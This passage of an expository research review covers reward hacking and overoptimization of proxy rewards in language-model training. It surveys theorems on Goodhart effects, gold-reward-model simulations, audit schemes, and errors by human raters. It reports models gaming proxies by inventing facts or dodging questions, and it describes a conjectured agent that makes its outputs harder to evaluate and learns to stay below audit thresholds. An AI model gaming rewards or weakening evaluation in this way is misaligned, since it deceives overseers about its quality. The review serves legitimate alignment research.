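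Hackability is also very weak evidence against a proxy. In the example with 100 drafts, M ranks about a quarter of all pairs of answers in the wrong order, yet choosing by M still raises quality a great deal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their definition counts reversals that would hardly ever arise in training, such as those involving a policy that scores badly at washing dishes because it is busy solving climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every pair of policies, but developers can often manage with a weaker guarantee.

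### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces the path that training takes. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in one direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises until the policy reaches a face and can go no further that way. Training then continues along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. The same thing happened to the person with well-being $x + 2y$ once the shared pool of resources ran out.

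Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated environments, such as grids with rewards at certain squares, and randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on which environments and rewards the researchers chose to generate, so it is weak evidence about language models, but the experiments show that optimizing a flawed proxy does not always lead to a decline.

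They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments. It is pessimistic because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within that angle might start to fall, and stopping this early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

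The developer still has to estimate the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using an expensive method such as expert judgment, which is another standard, and if the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. But estimating one angle is a much smaller task than scoring every output in training, and the experts' verdicts never become the training target. So the next standard in the chain can be used for an easier task than the one before it.

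### How extreme the errors can be

Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones are extremely rare. Other errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height, since some people are far more than a hundred times richer than average but nobody is a hundred times taller. A reward model would have heavy-tailed errors if it occasionally gave an enormous score to nonsense.

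El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy M as the true goal G plus an error, and keep only the top fraction of outputs ranked by M. They study how G and its correlation with M change among these outputs as the fraction shrinks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the results into four outcomes.

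| Goodhart outcome | What happens under ever stronger selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | M stays informative among top scorers, and average G goes to its maximum | G has a power-law distribution, and the error has a thinner power-law tail |
| Benign | M stops being informative among top scorers, but average G still goes to its maximum | G and the error are both normal |
| Weak | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum | G lies between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential |
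| Strong | Average G falls to its minimum | G is exponential, and low values of G tend to come with huge errors |

The 100 drafts are a benign case. M and G correlate at 0.71 over all answers, but at only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent by M. A developer who looked only at top answers would think the crowd's scores were nearly useless for telling them apart, even though choosing by those scores made the answers good. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the correlation among the top answers goes to zero as selection gets stricter, even when the goal and the error are themselves correlated, provided they are jointly normal. Average G still keeps growing as long as M and G are positively correlated to begin with.

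In the weak example with exponential errors, selection stops helping at a definite point. Suppose G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and errors average 0.1. Once the threshold for M is high enough, average G among the survivors stays at about 0.90 however much higher the threshold goes, which is not far below the maximum of 1. If errors averaged 1 instead, G would level off at about 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 the developer would get by choosing at random.

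Heavy-tailed errors can erase all the gains from selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average G under extreme selection returns to its value without selection. Almost every very high score then comes from a huge error, which is as likely on a bad answer as on a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that average G rises and then falls back to the same value when G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They call this strong Goodhart because the correlation between M and G turns negative among top scorers. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, it is weak because G ends at its average, not its minimum.

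El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the power-law case for how selective one can be. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99, choosing fewer than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few real standards come near that. But the rule is too strict for other distributions. When they gave both the goal and the error power-law tails, with the error's tail thicker, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million. Best-of-n sampling with a few dozen drafts is far less selective than that, though long training might come close.

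### When errors depend on the goal

All the favorable results for light-tailed errors outside the jointly normal case assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues show how easily that assumption can fail. In their example, quality is normally distributed and the error has mean zero at every level of quality. The error is normal with variance 4 for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Outstanding answers therefore get accurate scores, while a middling answer sometimes gets a very high one by luck. As selection gets stronger, lucky middling answers make up nearly all of those selected, and average quality approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection favors the upper end of the middling range.) If the errors were normal but independent of quality, average quality would grow without limit.

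Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example has the same structure with heavier tails. The lower an answer's quality, the larger its error tends to be, so the highest scores come from answers with G close to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, G declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then an even surer sign of a very bad answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which G has no minimum. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so checking its average and spread would not reveal a problem. Yet its tail is thickest for the worst outputs, and average G falls without limit.

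This kind of dependence seems likely for language models. Nonsense is unlike anything in a reward model's training data, so the model probably scores it more erratically than sensible answers. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains why simulations have found overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### Whether a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to keep the model near outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward is heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. If training makes such errors a million times more common,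 they occur in one output in a thousand and raise the average score by more than 1. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats, hundreds of times less than the 3.2 nats of best-of-64 sampling. With errors above a million, the same gain requires even less divergence.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can put much more weight on outputs whose probability has grown by a large factor. For the million-fold change above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9 nats, and for errors above a million it is 13.8, so the penalty rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average score when the tails are heavy but not as heavy as a power law.

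They also showed that, for such rewards, the highest score in best-of-n sampling grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where θ is 2 for normal-like tails, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavy ones. For 100 drafts, this factor is about 2 with normal-like tails and about 21 when θ is one half. These results limit how far the score can inflate, but they don't show that the outputs get better.

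Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked light-tailed for ordinary generated text, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scores very highly. Generating their highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search could not cover all possible strings, and newer reward models may behave differently.

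Maier and colleagues answer that nobody can know which outcome applies, because the error is M minus G and developers cannot observe G. They regard the strong outcome as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Their first point is only partly right, because developers can observe the tail of M. When M has a light tail, the error usually does too, since a huge error would normally produce a huge score. Developers can also cap the score, which removes infinite tails, but a cap may hide differences that matter, as when a trading system stops distinguishing between very large losses. How the error depends on the goal is much harder to observe, so that dependence is a better reason for caution than the tails are.

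### Effort that the evaluation does not reward

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, leave random errors aside and ask how an AI agent divides limited effort between the qualities its developers want. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer finds hard to measure. Their main result rests on four axioms:

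1. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training on it would be pointless.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to spend.

Let $w_i$ be how much the developer values dimension $i$, and $r_i$ how much the evaluation rewards it. The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the developer's own values, which the agent may have partly absorbed. The agent behaves as if it gave each dimension the effective weight

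$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Effort produces quality in each dimension with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang proved that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the ideal allocation would, and usually puts in less, and that the total value to the developer is always below the ideal. Their proof uses the ratio of each effective weight to the developer's weight for the same dimension, which is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. Since the budget is fixed, effort shifts toward dimensions with higher ratios. With diminishing returns, only one allocation is best for the developer, so shifting effort away from it loses value.

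The loss may be small. Suppose the developer values two dimensions equally, with weights of 1, but the evaluation covers only the first, with a reward weight of 1. The agent has 1 unit of effort, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally the agent would split its effort evenly, for a total quality of 1.41. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the covered dimension and total quality falls to 1.34, a loss of 5 percent. With a gap of 0.9, it spends 99 percent there and the loss is 23 percent. An agent that ignored the second dimension completely would lose 29 percent.

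Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model it is, but inevitable distortion can still be minor. The theorem compares the trained agent with an ideal one, but the developer's alternative is usually an untrained one. An agent that wasted half its effort and split the rest evenly would produce a total quality of 1.00. The trained agent with a gap of 0.9 produces 1.09, even though it almost entirely neglects a dimension that matters.

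The second axiom is also a stronger assumption than it appears. Wang and Huang say that an evaluator with a single overall score covers just one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But if the overall score were the sum of both qualities in the example, an agent that maximized it would choose the ideal allocation. The distortion comes from qualities that don't affect the score in the right proportion, and counting the scores an evaluator reports does not reveal how many such qualities there are. Real evaluators surely do miss some qualities, so the conclusion remains plausible, but it rests on that observation and does not follow from evaluators being finite.

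For agents that use tools, Wang and Huang add a fifth axiom, that the number of quality dimensions grows at least as fast as the number of interacting pairs of tools, because an agent may use each tool correctly and still combine them badly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who evaluates five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Coverage therefore approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang infer that hacking gets worse without bound, but the earlier theorem shows only that the loss is above zero, and many of the new dimensions may hardly matter.

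### Falling below the starting point

For a developer deciding whether to train at all, the important comparison is with the model before training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this comparison to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. By that definition, selecting among the 100 drafts is not reward hacking, and neither is neglecting the uncovered dimension if the trained agent still does better than the untrained one. Independent heavy-tailed errors at worst return the true reward to its level before selection. The true reward ends up clearly below that level only in the cases where the error and the goal are dependent.

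Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that very capable systems may do much worse than the starting point. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is a policy with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective and rearranges the world to suit it.

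They show that a sufficiently capable agent will cross the threshold if its proxy contains too little information about the true reward. That information, measured in bits, can't exceed the length of the message the proxy was built from, such as a set of preference labels. They argue that a safe proxy would need an impractical number of bits. But if the agent's capability is limited by the right amount, optimizing a flawed proxy gives valuable results, much as in the experiments where the true reward rose before it fell.

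The theorem depends on the assumption that the second baseline is far below the first, meaning that nearly all the outcomes a capable agent might aim for are close to worthless. This is plausible for a system that can reshape the world, but not for one that chooses among 100 drafts by the same language model, because nearly all of those drafts are readable answers to the question. The same standard can therefore be safe for choosing drafts but dangerous as the sole objective of a powerful agent.

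### When the agent can weaken the evaluation

In most of these models, the standard stays fixed while something else exploits its errors. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that can degrade the evaluation itself. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent moves its effort to whatever the evaluation covers, and the developer can respond by covering more. In the Campbell regime, the agent puts some of its effort into making its outputs harder to assess, for example by producing long, intricate chains of reasoning, so the evaluation covers less than before.

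One conjecture is that agents shift from Goodhart to Campbell at some threshold of capability. An agent with few resources gains most by using them to improve real quality. As its resources grow, further work on quality brings smaller gains, until the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. If the shift is sharp enough, a more capable agent may be worse for the developer over some range of capability.

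Wang and Huang say they have not proved this. Their argument assumes that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and they have not shown in general that the balance of gains and losses reverses only once. It also holds the evaluation system fixed while the agent improves. Developers would normally improve the evaluation too, perhaps with help from equally capable models, and the conjecture does not establish whether the agent or the evaluation would improve faster.

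## Simulations in which one reward model plays the part of the truth

Nobody can plot how well a chatbot matches intent as its proxy score rises, but researchers can plot a similar curve by treating one reward model as correct by definition. This gold reward model labels the comparisons used to train a second reward model, the proxy. It then scores the responses produced by optimizing against the proxy, so the researchers know their "true" quality exactly.

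### The experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 because measuring small effects repeatedly with human labels would have cost too much. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses from a GPT-3 language model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

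The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast further optimization cancels the gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and the whole gain has gone at $d = 5$. Getting that far would take some 200 billion samples, so in practice only reinforcement learning could do it.

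Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as proxy size grew. More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score, but training on the same data four times did not.

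The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. This is weak evidence about larger models, since Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and both are tiny by today's standards. A KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. KL divergence was a poor way to compare selection pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement.

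### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They imagine choosing among responses whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, they prove that the gain in gold score is at most

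$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The $K$ in this bound yields the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed. The other term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are candidates for the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. So the developer can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

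A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If gains are proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, though, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises them by only about 40 percent.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each pick from up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, while $M$ itself explained 57.1 percent. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments leave little doubt that returns diminish sharply, but the exact formula is less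 certain.

This law describes the height of the peak, not the fall after it. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so its scores are right on average and more optimization never hurts. Real proxies are worse estimates. Aouad and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a language model, and they have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

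### Proxy gains that the gold score does not match

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train language models, and borrowed their vocabulary from economics, where a firm that lobbies a regulator for favors collects "rent" without producing anything of value. In their study the language model is the firm and the proxy is the regulator. They put both scores on a common scale, call the proxy score minus the gold score rent, and measure how much of an improvement is rent with a capture index:

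$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 points and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 40 percent. At 100 percent, the whole proxy gain is rent because the gold score has not changed. Above 100 percent, the gold score has fallen.

The language models and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters each and came from the open Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. The gold score was the average of the scores from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that each agreed with the gold score on 79.8 percent of held-out comparisons. They trained a Qwen and a Llama language model against each proxy for 600 steps, with three runs per combination.

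| Language model | Proxy | Capture index | Invents details | Leaves questions unanswered | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Before training | | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score was therefore rent. The share was higher for the Llama language model, perhaps because it started weaker and had less real quality to gain. The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing as it had in 2022, and by the end of training it was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run with the Qwen model and Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, so nearly all later gains in proxy score were rent.

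Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most runs. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A single run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, within the range of the main runs. The penalty also let the models drift more than 100 nats from where they began.

### Inventing facts and avoiding questions

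The last three columns of the table come from questions whose answers the researchers knew in advance. They asked about 300 things that don't exist, such as the provisions of a made-up "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. An honest model would say it couldn't verify the made-up items. An AI judge sorted the responses, and when the researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand, they found one borderline error. This is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the gold models being right.

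Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time, but they had already done so most of the time before training. The proxy mainly failed to correct this problem and made it somewhat worse. The Llama proxy changed behavior more. Models trained against it invented far less, but they also stopped answering real questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The Llama language model's correct answers fell from 35 percent to 2 percent.

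The researchers conclude that models learn whatever their proxy scores highly. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, while the Llama proxy scored them about the same in the Qwen model's answers. But in the Llama model's answers, the Llama proxy scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher, and training still made that model invent less. Perhaps explaining how to look something up scored better than either. If so, a developer can't predict what a model will learn by comparing the scores of only two kinds of response.

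Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, did not increase. Both proxies scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, although the gold score put them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Because the proxies neither penalized nor rewarded sycophancy, a model gained nothing from more of it. Selection therefore did not amplify this error, which fits the earlier point that a fallible standard does not necessarily decay.

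Formatting also accounted for 35 percent of the rent when the language model and the proxy were both Qwen, and longer responses accounted for between 14 and 30 percent across the four combinations. In best-of-64 sampling, increasing the proxy's training data from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 reduced the capture index from 42 percent to 17 percent. Choosing a proxy from a different family than the language model barely affected the index.

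### Auditing with the gold score

Wang, Du and colleagues then used the gold models in training. An audited response received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if its rent was unusually high. The researchers varied the frequency of audits and adjusted the penalty to keep frequency times severity constant. Because training now used the gold score, they no longer trusted it as a neutral measure. Instead, they had two Gemma 4 models, from a family unrelated to the other models, judge how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

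| Training reward (Qwen model, Qwen proxy) | Share audited | Gold score | Capture index | Judges' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 1.67 | 41% | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 1.72 | 20% | 67.2% |
| Moderate audits | 5% | 1.71 | 21% | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 1.90 | 11% | 71.4% |
| Audits where the two proxies disagree | 8.2% | 1.67 | 5% | 73.1% |
| Gold score only | 100% | 2.24 | −26% | 75.7% |
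| Lower of two proxy scores | 0% | 1.78 | 22% | 61.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. A tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points, with most of the gain between frequencies of 2 and 5 percent. Rare audits halved the capture index by holding down the proxy score, but they hardly improved the win rate, so a low capture index alone is not evidence of good answers. The researchers think that occasional huge fines make training erratic. Frequent audits also put more gold scores into training, which might explain part of the benefit. A run with 5 percent audits and no fines reached a win rate of only 68.0 percent, so the extra gold scores do not seem to be the main cause at that frequency. There was no such run at 20 percent.

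Auditing responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy gave the best result short of full gold training, though each audit was no more efficient than a random one. A model can also learn the rule that triggers these audits. Under the targeted audits, 3.7 percent more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so this is only a hint that the audits were becoming less effective.

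### Whether two gold models are two standards

Averaging two gold models can offset faults particular to one of them, but not faults they share. The two correlated at 0.925 on the original models' responses and preferred the same response in 91.4 percent of 444 test pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the series both belong to, eight reward models from one developer, all trained on the same 26 million comparisons. People verified a small part of that data. Language models labeled more of it using human examples as a guide, and reward models and language models together filtered the rest with no human involvement. The two gold models started from different language models, but any mistake in the shared data could have reached both.

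Suppose each gold score is the sum of true quality, an error that both models share, and an error of its own, all independent. A correlation of 0.925 between the two scores then means that a model's own error makes up 7.5 percent of the variance in its score, while quality and shared error make up the rest in unknown proportions. Using two models does help with the narrower problem of a gold model favoring its own family. Wang, Du and colleagues found that Qwen proxies favored Qwen responses with either gold model, so the result did not depend on that bias.

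Other tests show that these gold models often make mistakes. Malik and colleagues had models from the series pick the one factually accurate response out of four. The Llama-based model succeeded 84.6 percent of the time and the Qwen-based model 79.9 percent. When the models had to pick the response that followed a precise instruction, the figures were 66.3 and 50.0 percent.

The Gemma judges are a more independent check. They agreed with the gold score on 85.4 and 86.4 percent of the test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, agreed on 87.0 percent of the pairs it decided. The gold models agreed with each other more often, as one would expect if they shared errors. But unreliable judging could also explain the difference, since both Gemma models often chose the same position, first or second, when the order of the responses was swapped.

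In the runs in the last row of the audit table, the training reward was the lower of two proxies' scores, and the gold models had no influence on training. The gold score was higher than with training on one proxy, at 1.78 against 1.67, but the judges rated the result worse, at 61.4 percent against 66.6. The responses were also much longer, averaging 728 tokens against 424. Either the gold models scored long answers too high or the judges scored them too low. There were only two such runs, but they show that the choice of standard can reverse the verdict on a method for preventing overoptimization.

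### A warning score that failed along with the proxy

A measure that is never used in training can still go wrong if its errors resemble the proxy's. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions against a proxy they had written by hand. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and they used the correct answers in place of a gold model. Accuracy fell from 50.0 percent to 7.2 percent, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent.

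They had also built a Confidence Theater Score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, and they kept it out of training. The score still rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, because it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy rewarded. After training, nearly every response was wrong and scored about 0.99, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Among the medical company's 100 drafts, selecting on the crowd's scores inflated the physicians' scores in the same way when the crowd's errors were correlated with the physicians'.

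A second check tested whether citations looked plausible. It passed all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. For a bare case name, the check required only that each party's name have at least three letters.

The proxy was easy to exploit, and the warning score was weak. Even before training, responses with higher scores were slightly less likely to be correct. The collapse in accuracy may also be partly an accident of the set-up. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, the proxy rewarded more words than would fit, and the instructions put the answer at the end, where the limit would cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell this apart from a learned reluctance to answer. The warning score performed poorly under either explanation. They conclude that such a measure must be structurally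 independent of the proxy, which seems right, though their best evidence of failure came from having the correct answers.

### Accuracy on a test set and the quality of the trained model

Most developers have neither a gold model nor a full set of answers, so they choose a reward model by its accuracy on labeled comparisons. If a proxy's score is quality plus independent normal noise, that accuracy determines the discount in Gao and colleagues' formula. The crowd's scores for the 100 drafts, which ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly, overstated the quality of the chosen answer by a factor of two. A proxy that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly overstates it by only about a tenth. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on test comparisons hold up equally well under optimization.

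Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a looser link. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and how well the optimized model did was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to different results. Best-of-n sampling caused almost no decline in gold score with one gold model, but nearly every proxy caused a decline with another, whose training data had 15 percent of the labels flipped. So the amount of overoptimization in a simulation depends partly on which model the researchers choose as the gold model.

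Part of the problem is that a test set may contain the wrong comparisons. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward responses that the gold model ranks highly. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the test predicted the results of this training better when the preferred responses in the test ranked near the top. For best-of-n, which changes the outputs less, comparisons between middling and poor responses were more informative. Including more responses per prompt also made accuracy a better predictor.

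Experiments outside simulations also find that accuracy is informative, but how informative depends heavily on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the trained models' ratings, while accuracy on another explained more than 60 percent. Scores on RewardBench 2 likewise did little to distinguish decent reward models from good ones in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and saw no consistent gain on newer benchmarks as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90.

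A benchmark designer could respond by choosing test items that predict overoptimization in simulations. Kim, Kang and colleagues tried this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) and found that it helps up to a point. In keeping with Goodhart's law, benchmark designs that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. The researchers therefore recommend treating overoptimization as a useful tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

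### The gap that a simulation cannot measure

Simulations are good at showing the mechanism. The researchers know the gold score of every response, so a fall in that score is no artifact of noisy human labels, and they can change the proxy's size or data while keeping everything else fixed. But the gap between a proxy and intent has two parts:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{intent} = (\text{proxy} - \text{gold}) + (\text{gold} - \text{intent})$$

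A simulation measures only the first, so figures from such experiments may be too low or too high. In the runs where both model and proxy were Qwen, 41 percent of the gain was rent and the gold score supported the other 59 percent. If half of that 59 percent was also an error, about 70 percent of the total gain was not real. If the gold models missed some real improvements, the true figure would be lower than 41 percent.

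It is hard to know whether simulations understate or overstate the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues worried that their results might not carry over to people because reward models' errors are correlated. If the proxy and gold models make the same mistakes, the measured gap will be too small. The worry is realistic, since Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data. But many simulations use proxies far smaller than a developer would choose, which probably exaggerates the gap.

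The more important limitation for the regress argument is that these experiments mostly show only that a proxy decays when developers optimize against it. The argument also needs the gold standard to decay when developers optimize against that. Only one experiment here comes close to testing this. Wang, Du and colleagues trained a model directly on the gold score for 600 steps. Although the gold score may well have become inflated, their judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 75.7 percent of the time, the highest rate of any run.

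## Studies of human raters, experts, automated tests and AI judges as standards

Outside simulations, the standard itself can be wrong. Researchers have looked for errors by human raters, experts, automated tests and AI judges, both on ordinary outputs and on outputs optimized, through selection or training, to satisfy the standard.

### Human raters and confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and asked a separate group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also had trouble separating one fault from another. When the researchers substituted a response to a different prompt, raters reported more factual errors in it, although the mismatch did not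 affect whether its facts were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to sound either cautious or authoritative and hid these instructions from the raters. They then checked 300 of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with factual errors were:

| Instructed tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
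| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

A developer who chose the tone with the fewest errors reported by crowdworkers would have picked the one in which the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone, so the order in the last column could be due to chance, but the crowdworkers' undercount is too large to be chance. With an authoritative tone, they reported one error for every eleven the researchers found, although the researchers had asked them to look facts up.

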